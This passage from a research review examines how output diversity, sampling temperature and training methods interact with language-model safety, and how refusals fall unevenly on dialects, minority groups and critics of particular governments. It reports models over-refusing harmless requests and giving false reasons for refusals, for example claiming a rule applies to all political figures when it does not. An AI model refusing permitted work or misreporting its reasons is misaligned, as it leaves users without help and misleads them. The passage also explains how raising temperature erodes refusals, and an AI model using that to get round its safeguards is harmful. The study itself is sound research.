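If each answer has a probability ρ = 0.001 of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful answer is about 1% in ten answers, 9.5% in 100 and 63% in 1,000. A model can therefore look very safe when a tester samples each prompt once, but still give a harmful answer to someone who samples a prompt 100 times. To cut the risk over 100 answers to 1%, the developer would need to reduce ρ to about 0.0001.

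The formula assumes that answers are independent, which is less accurate when a model's answers vary little. Suppose a fully collapsed model always gives the same answer to a given prompt, and that answer is harmful for one prompt in 1,000. If a randomly chosen prompt is sampled 100 times, the chance of getting any harmful answer is only 0.1%. But if one answer is harmful, all 100 are, so the expected number of harmful answers is 0.1, the same as for a model with the same harm rate and independent answers. The collapsed model is safer when an attacker needs only one harmful answer, as with instructions for a weapon, but the two are equally bad when each harmful answer does separate damage, as with insults.

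Klypa and Cherednichenko found the same effect with correct answers instead of harmful ones. They trained a mathematics model with either the standard loss or their own, which preserves more variety, then gave it 16 attempts at each problem. On one test, their loss raised the share of problems with at least one correct answer from 34.2% to 39.3%, while the average share of correct attempts fell from 12.5% to 12.0%. Variety could help someone looking for a harmful answer in the same way, even if the average answer were no more dangerous.

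Variety need not raise ρ itself. If the answers fall into groups by idea,

ρ = Σ (share of answers with an idea × harmful rate for that idea)

The effect of greater diversity on ρ depends on how risky the added answers are. In the poisoning example, moving from 92% dinner parties and 8% hospitals to a 60–40 split leaves ρ unchanged if both kinds of scene are equally likely to contain a usable recipe. If 0.05% of dinner-party scenes and 0.3% of hospital scenes contain one, the same move raises ρ from 0.07% to 0.15%. A developer can filter the added answers before training on them, as Samuel and colleagues did with rewritten answers from the base model.

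Raising the temperature makes every unlikely continuation more likely, including those that safety training suppressed. Suppose that at a temperature of 1, a model begins its reply to a harmful request with a refusal 99% of the time and with an answer 1% of the time. A temperature of T raises the odds to the power 1/T, so at T = 2 the odds of refusal fall from 99 to 1 to about 10 to 1, and the model answers about 9% of the time. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) proposes a method for preserving refusals at high temperatures.

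Moderate temperatures seem less of a problem. In Janiak and colleagues' tests, raising the temperature from 0.1 to 1 tripled the DPO model's embedding diversity, while its average harmful compliance went from 5.7% to 5.0%. With best-of-16, harmful compliance fell from 52% to 42%. The 16 candidates are nearly identical at a temperature of 0.1, and more varied candidates are more likely to include a safe answer for the reward model to select.

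### Safety checks on methods that add variety

Zhang and colleagues report that verbalized sampling, which asks a model for several answers with their probabilities, increased variety without reducing safety. But a reply with several answers is more likely to include a harmful one than a reply with a single answer. If each of five stories independently has a 0.1% chance of being harmful, the reply has about a 0.5% chance of containing a harmful story. Safety checks should therefore measure the rate of harm per reply as well as per answer.

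Klypa and Cherednichenko tested their training method, TOFU, on two models with existing safeguards. They also tested one of its two parts, GEM, on its own. GEM is a loss calculated on sharpened probabilities.

| Model and training | Distinct answers in ten | Not refused, MaliciousInstruct | Not refused, HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, standard | 6.5 | 54.4% | 82.2% |
| Qwen3 8B, GEM | 7.6 | 61.9% | 83.4% |
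| Qwen3 8B, TOFU | 7.9 | 56.8% | 79.5% |
| Phi-4 14B, standard | 5.8 | 49.3% | 79.4% |
| Phi-4 14B, GEM | 7.2 | 56.7% | 82.2% |
| Phi-4 14B, TOFU | 7.5 | 52.4% | 81.7% |

The paper on TOFU concludes that the method does not make safe models more vulnerable. This is a little generous, because failures to refuse rose by two to three points in three of the four comparisons and fell by about three in the other, though changes this small could easily be chance. GEM did worse. Its failures rose by more than seven points on MaliciousInstruct for both models, even though it produced less variety than TOFU. The extra harm therefore seems to depend on how a method adds variety, not simply on how much it adds.

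These models were also poor subjects for the test because their safeguards were weak. Even after standard tuning, they failed to refuse about half of the requests in one set and four-fifths of those in the other. A method that barely changes weak safeguards could still damage stronger ones.

### Variety during safety training

A model may also need varied attempts in order to learn safe behaviour. Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to reason about whether a request is harmful. Their method, TARS, has two training stages:

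1. The model imitates about 3,600 examples of reasoning and answers that DeepSeek-R1 wrote for harmful prompts.
2. Reinforcement learning follows on 2,000 harmful and harmless prompts, including harmless look-alikes from OR-Bench. The reward is for safety on harmful prompts and for helpfulness on harmless ones.

As in ordinary safety fine-tuning, using only harmful prompts in the second stage made the model refuse harmless requests too, and its replies became much shorter.

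The researchers also varied how strongly the first stage changed the model. The intermediate setting, which they call lightweight, led to the best balance between resisting jailbreaks and answering XSTest's harmless prompts. They suggest that heavier training made the model too sure of one way of responding, which left it with less to explore in the second stage. To check, they sampled eight answers to each harmless prompt after the first stage and scored them with the reward model:

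| First stage | Average score | Best score of eight | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very light | 0.893 | 0.947 | 0.054 |
| Lightweight (TARS) | 0.912 | 0.950 | 0.038 |
| Heavy | 0.849 | 0.912 | 0.064 |

Kim and colleagues treat the best score among eight answers as a sign of diversity, but that score also rises when all eight answers are better. The lightweight model has the highest average and the smallest gap between average and best, whereas greater variety would usually widen that gap. The experiment is good evidence for a lighter first stage, but weak evidence that variety explains the benefit.

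TARS's training method provides a stronger theoretical reason to want varied attempts. The method, GRPO, is a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If all the answers are equally safe, none scores above average for safety, and the model learns nothing about safety from that prompt. When each answer has a 50% chance of being harmful, 99% of groups of eight contain both safe and harmful answers, but when the chance is 1%, fewer than 8% do.

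*Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (2026) describes "advantage collapse", in which a group of answers gives the model no contrast between safe and harmful behaviour to learn from. This can happen even when the answers remain random, because they may still rarely cross the line between safe and harmful. Eight differently worded refusals, for example, provide no such contrast. The proposed remedy favours groups with a clear contrast and supplies a safe reference answer when there is none.

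### Which conflicts are built in

Any content policy removes some variety, because it forbids some answers. The unavoidable loss can be very small. If a model can write 100 equally likely poisoning scenes and five contain a usable recipe, a perfect policy leaves 95. More generally, removing the harmful answers and rescaling the rest gives

π_safe(y) = π(y) / (1 − ρ), for every allowed answer y

The probabilities of all allowed answers grow by the same factor, so their relative frequencies don't change. A large loss of diversity is unavoidable only when the policy forbids most of what the model could say, as with a request for a nerve agent recipe, and in that case the loss is intended. The added risk from repeated sampling is also unavoidable, as long as ρ is above zero and the answers are not all the same.

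Much of the remaining conflict comes from how developers train models. Suppose the content policy allows two equally helpful scenes, but the safety model scores one at 1 and the other at 0.95 because the second names a poison. If the reward is helpfulness multiplied by safety, the rewards differ by 0.05. With a penalty setting of β = 0.02, training multiplies the odds in favour of the blander scene by e^2.5, or about 12.

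A cut-off can keep training from favouring the blandest safe answers by giving all safe answers the same score. On harmful prompts, TARS gives full safety marks to every answer with a harm score below 0.1, a threshold Kim and colleagues chose to leave the model more freedom to explore. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* proposes applying the penalty for moving away from the original model only on harmless prompts. This is meant to limit over-refusal, but it should also help preserve whatever variety the model had on those prompts.

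It is still unknown how much safety training itself affects output diversity, because none of these experiments trained the same model with and without safety data and then counted the distinct acceptable answers. The checks on diversity methods report average rates of harmful compliance, but not how often at least one of many answers is harmful. Both measurements would take fairly little compute on small open models. It is harder to find out whether the results would hold for the largest models, since only their developers can retrain them.

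## How refusals limit topics, groups and viewpoints

A model can word its answers in many ways and still limit what people can say with it, because its refusals affect some subjects, groups, dialects and political positions more than others. A low overall refusal rate can hide this unevenness, much as Fable 5's low overall fallback rate hid how often biologists were diverted.

### How filters come to link groups with harm

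Filters and reward models learn what is harmful from examples that people have labelled, and the labels are often skewed. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) give two reasons in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*. Annotators who don't know African American English often mistake it for abuse, and many toxic comments attack minorities, so words such as "gay" and "Muslim" appear disproportionately in the toxic examples.

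Suppose that 10% of all comments in a training set are toxic, but 40% of those that mention Muslims are. A harmless remark whose other words halve the odds of toxicity gets a score of about 5% if it mentions no group and 25% if it mentions Muslims. A filter with a 20% cut-off blocks only the version that mentions Muslims. Better labels wouldn't entirely fix this, because if comments about Muslims really are toxic more often, even an accurate filter with a single cut-off will tend to block harmless comments about Muslims more often than other harmless comments. *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (2021) notes that when platforms use such filters to check posts, they suppress Black authors' speech more often than other people's.

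Xu and colleagues tested four ways of making GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, less toxic. They measured perplexity, which is higher when a model assigns a text a lower probability. One method, which steers the model with a toxicity classifier as it writes, multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in mainstream white English and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minorities. As they increased the strength of another method, perplexity on African American English went from about three times as high as on mainstream English to almost 400 times as high at the strongest setting. That setting is extreme, but the gap widened with every method as detoxification became stronger.

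Preference data can teach the same association. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues, 2024) audited Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dataset, which developers have used to train more than 200 models. Crowdworkers asked a model for help in one part of the dataset and tried to provoke harmful replies in the other, without being given a definition of harm. The words "old" and "young" appear more often in the helpful part, while "Muslim" and "Jewish" appear more often in the harmless part.

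The researchers trained three older models on the dataset and asked them harmless questions about discrimination, adapted from XSTest, with a different group in each version. GPT-2 refused 92% of the questions about African Americans, 88% of those about Hispanic people and 20% of those about older people. To find out whether the identity terms were responsible, the researchers removed every conversation whose prompt contained one of 50 such terms, and trained the models again. These are the refusal rates on the original XSTest prompts:

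| Model | Safe prompts, full data | Safe prompts, terms removed | Unsafe prompts, full data | Unsafe prompts, terms removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 34% | 23% | 61% | 49% |
| OPT | 26% | 21% | 63% | 59% |
| Pythia | 16% | 17% | 44% | 39% |

GPT-2 also refused fewer harmless questions about almost every group, so the terms do seem to matter. But all three models refused fewer unsafe prompts, and Pythia did slightly worse on both measures. The experiment is useful, but removing the conversations is a poor remedy because it discards real attacks along with the misleading association.

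Some of these refusals were probably failures to understand the prompt. In a sample of 4,200 replies that crowdworkers had preferred as harmless, 45% were harmless only because the model had failed to give a useful answer, for example because it had not understood the question. A model trained on such replies learns to apologise, and the researchers' keyword search counted apologies as refusals. Newer models show much smaller gaps. One example is Llama 3.1 8B's higher refusal rate on benign prompts about Jewish people in Al Hasan and Biswas's audit.

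### Reward models and African American English

A reward model that misjudges a dialect could pass the problem on to every model it helps to train. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, used software to rewrite 1,843 prompts and their pairs of answers in African American English. They then checked how often 17 reward models gave the better answer the higher score. All 17 did worse on the rewritten versions, by 4 percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12.

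These mistakes can make a model less safe as well as less helpful. For a request in mainstream English for a partner's iPhone PIN, one reward model correctly scored a refusal above an answer that gave the PIN. When the same request and answers were in African American English, it scored the answer with the PIN higher.

The evidence that reward models penalise the dialect itself is weaker. All 17 models scored mainstream answers higher than the software's translations into African American English, but on 2,365 pairs of texts written by people, 11 models scored the African American English version higher. The models may have been penalising awkward translation, since African American English speakers had rated the naturalness of the software's spelling changes at only 3 out of 5. However, the human-written texts came without prompts, and reward models normally score responses to prompts.

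Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, also found no consistent penalty. Eight of ten reward models had a significant preference for one dialect, but which one depended on the task. On average they favoured standard English for algorithm problems and African American English for logic and planning, and all the effects were small. Language models showed a clearer gap in ability, solving about 3 percentage points fewer reasoning problems written in African American English than in standard English. Typing errors and translation into other languages lowered accuracy by at most 1.2 points. The dialect gap appeared in every model family, including GPT-5.5.

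Neither study measured refusals. If reward models are less reliable in a dialect, its speakers could well get more needless refusals and more harmful answers, but researchers would have to test the finished models to know.

### Which leaders a model will criticise

The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, tested whether refusals also depend on whom the user wants to criticise. For *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), researchers in Australia asked ten models from six companies in March 2026 for a protest flyer and a satirical limerick about leaders and institutions in ten places. Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities, while Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US don't.

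The models refused 34% of these requests about the restrictive places and 14% of those about the permissive ones. The averages conceal large differences:

| Model | Permissive places | Restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

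One of the two OpenAI models refused about equally often in both groups, 23% and 24%.

The reasons the models gave were often false. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to write a flyer against Turkey's president and added, "This applies to any political figure, regardless of country." But it wrote all five flyers requested against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles III, and none against Xi Jinping, the king of Thailand or the Saudi crown prince. Gemini 3 Pro sometimes cited Thailand's law against insulting the monarchy, which doesn't apply to someone in Australia.

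Restrictive laws can't fully explain the refusals, because Taiwan strongly protects speech and still had the fifth-highest refusal rate. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% of requests about Taiwan and 7.5% of those about the other four permissive places. Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick, however, wrote every flyer requested against Turkey's president. The models may have learned to avoid topics treated as sensitive in their training data, whether or not a law forbids discussing them.

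Other types of request showed no such gap. The models refused 41% of requests for an opinion about a government in both groups of places, and over 90% of requests to justify or satirise violence. But the opinions they gave differed in ways that a refusal rate does not measure. They were less likely to say that there were good reasons to protest in restrictive places, and 57% of the replies against protesting there mentioned risk, compared with 12% for permissive places. All 60 opinions that DeepSeek-V3.2 gave on China's leaders or government were favourable.

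The Oversight Board doesn't say what caused the differences, and its study design couldn't show it. The ten places differ in many ways besides their laws, and repeating a request five times doesn't increase the number of places compared. The odds of a refusal were an estimated 8.6 times as high for restrictive places after allowing for differences between models, places and targets, but the confidence interval runs from 2.75 to 27. All prompts were in English, and the researchers switched off the cloud providers' filters and told the models to follow instructions exactly. People who use the companies' own apps may therefore see quite different refusal rates.

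### Refusals that change within weeks

A single test can also go out of date quickly. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) introduces AI Watchman, a system that runs the same test every two weeks. It asks models to repeat the text of 3,121 Wikipedia pages on 421 social issues, and records how often they refuse. From July to September 2025, GPT-4.1 refused 3.9% of the pages, GPT-5 1.2%, and DeepSeek about 2.5%. DeepSeek refused 31% of pages on topics sensitive in China, compared with 5% for GPT-4.1 and 0.4% for GPT-5.

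GPT-5's advantage over GPT-4.1 may have little to do with social issues. About 70% of GPT-4.1's refusals cited the length of the text, compared with 5% of GPT-5's. Excluding those refusals, both models refused about 1.1–1.2% of pages. Length was not always a convincing reason, since GPT-4.1 cited it when refusing a page on the persecution of Uyghurs in China but repeated more than 380 longer pages.

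Refusal rates for some topics changed abruptly. GPT-4.1's rate for pages on Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60% in the last two weeks of August, while GPT-5's did not increase. In early September, GPT-5's rate for abortion rose from 0% to 20%, as Texas legislators passed a bill against distributors of abortion pills. OpenAI announced no policy change on either subject, and Dai and colleagues acknowledge they can only speculate about the causes.

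These jumps come from small samples. The jump for abortion came from two pages, "History of abortion" and "Medical abortion". To check for random variation, the researchers asked GPT-4.1, whose refusals on abortion had also risen, to repeat the main abortion page 100 more times. It refused outright 88 times and avoided the task the other 12. But it also refused a page on anti-abortion movements 75 times out of 100, although it had repeated that page in the regular tests. One run per page can therefore easily mislead, and without 100 runs from before September, we can't tell how much the policy or the model changed.

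The test also leaves out what Dai and colleagues call non-explicit refusals. When DeepSeek was asked to repeat a text about Taiwan, it produced one that called the island an "inalienable part of China". GPT-5 often offered a summary or a redacted version. Safe completions can make this narrowing harder to notice, because a student who asks about a massacre and gets a bland summary may not realise that anything is missing.

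### A pull towards neutral labels

Researchers increasingly use language models to classify text, so a model's caution about taking sides could also distort their findings. Rogers and Zhang (2025), in *A bias towards neutrality?*, collected over 14,000 posts about the war in Ukraine from Weibo, a Chinese social network. GPT-3.5 labelled most of them neutral. Experts relabelled many of these as pro-Russian, including posts that smeared Ukrainian refugees. A researcher who relied on the model's labels would have concluded that the discussion was fairly balanced.

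Rogers and Zhang gave the same task to four other models to see whether guardrails were responsible. They already knew how often each model refused to complete stereotypes such as "why are older men". Llama 2 refused most, followed by Mistral, Qwen and Falcon. All four labelled most posts neutral, and the models that refused more often also labelled more posts neutral.

This is weak evidence that guardrails cause the bias. Two rankings of four models match by chance one time in 24, and the differences in labelling were small. Falcon, which readily completed offensive stereotypes, was nearly as neutral as Llama. The models may instead have missed slang or sarcasm that the experts recognised, or the experts may have read too much into some posts. One post they counted as pro-Russian reported that Hungary would not support sanctions on Russian nuclear energy. The models are also several years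 old.

### Free expression and editorial choice

Opponents of refusals on lawful speech point out that international human rights law protects criticism of governments especially strongly. The Oversight Board argues that companies share the responsibility to respect that right. One model can underlie a bank's assistant, a writing app and a search tool, so its refusals affect far more people than one publisher's would. Chatbots also make omissions harder to spot. Dai and colleagues observe that a search engine lists sources, whereas a chatbot gives a single answer, often without a source.

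A counterargument is that freedom of expression doesn't entitle anyone to have a model write for them. Someone whose request for a flyer is refused can write it themselves or use another model. Just as a newspaper may decline to print a partisan leaflet, a developer may decide that its model won't write one, especially if it wants people of all political views to trust the model. Refusing to write demeaning material can also protect the people it targets and their freedom to speak. Poor moderation on Facebook contributed to the genocide of the Rohingya in Myanmar, and online harassment silences members of minorities.

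The reply is convincing for demeaning material, and the Oversight Board itself holds that platforms should remove posts that incite violence. It is also convincing for a model that writes no protest flyers at all, which is unhelpful but treats every leader alike. It doesn't work for a model that mocks the British king but refuses to mock the Thai one, citing a general rule. The Board could find no such rule, and no one has chosen to defend this difference in treatment as an editorial policy.

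A better defence of the difference is that Thailand imprisons people for insulting the king. The prompts didn't say where the user was, so the flyer could have been for Bangkok. But people who protest there usually know more about the law than a chatbot could tell them. A model that writes the flyer and warns the user about the law would protect the few who don't, without refusing everyone else.

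### Balance, user settings and published rules

Balanced answers suit contested questions, and Anthropic trains Claude to be politically even-handed. These answers keep the model from campaigning, but they are useless to someone who needs a campaign flyer. They also give every user much the same overview and can make a settled question look open. The Weibo labels show how easily a habit of choosing the middle can lead to factual errors.

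User-set preferences would let people choose a viewpoint or a sharper tone. xAI, which makes Grok, says it aims to "maximize" user control, and Grok 4 Fast wrote every critical flyer and limerick requested. But the people the text is about don't choose the settings, and Grok also wrote 35% of the requested limericks depicting or endorsing violence against leaders, the highest rate of any model. A developer could combine user settings with fixed limits on threats and demeaning content. Settings can also encourage a model to repeat users' opinions back to them, and they create a record of users' politics, which could be dangerous in a country that jails critics.

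Published rules come closest to meeting both concerns, because they leave the developer free to choose and let outsiders check that it treats everyone alike. The Oversight Board wants companies to publish how they respond to government demands, and to tell users when a law or company policy has affected an answer. Its paper *An Export We Don't Want* also calls for continuous assessment by independent experts. Social media companies often block a post only in the country whose law forbids it, and developers could limit refusals by country too.

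The flyer and limerick tests took only 400 requests per model, so a developer could easily run them before each release and compare refusal rates for different leaders. It should publish the rates as well as the gap between them, because a model that refuses the requests for every leader has no gap. Regular monitoring by outsiders costs more. Dai and colleagues estimate that running AI Watchman weekly for a year would cost $11,000–14,000 in API fees, and that repeating the requests enough to measure random variation could multiply this by a hundred.

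Published rules can also attract political pressure. China requires generated content to reflect "core socialist values", and in July 2025 the Trump administration said the federal government would buy only models that are "ideologically neutral". Calvert (2026), in *Chilling Political Dissent*, notes that the US Federal Trade Commission has since sought comments on a policy against "ideologically motivated distortions" in answers to factual questions. Officials can attack specific parts of a detailed public rule, although when rules are secret they can apply the same pressure without the public seeing it.

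Giving users an honest reason for each refusal is also difficult. If a separate filter blocks a request, the developer can record which rule it applied and show it to the user. But if the model refuses because of something it learned in training, there may be no rule to show, and the model's explanation may be as unreliable as Claude's statement that it treats all political figures alike.
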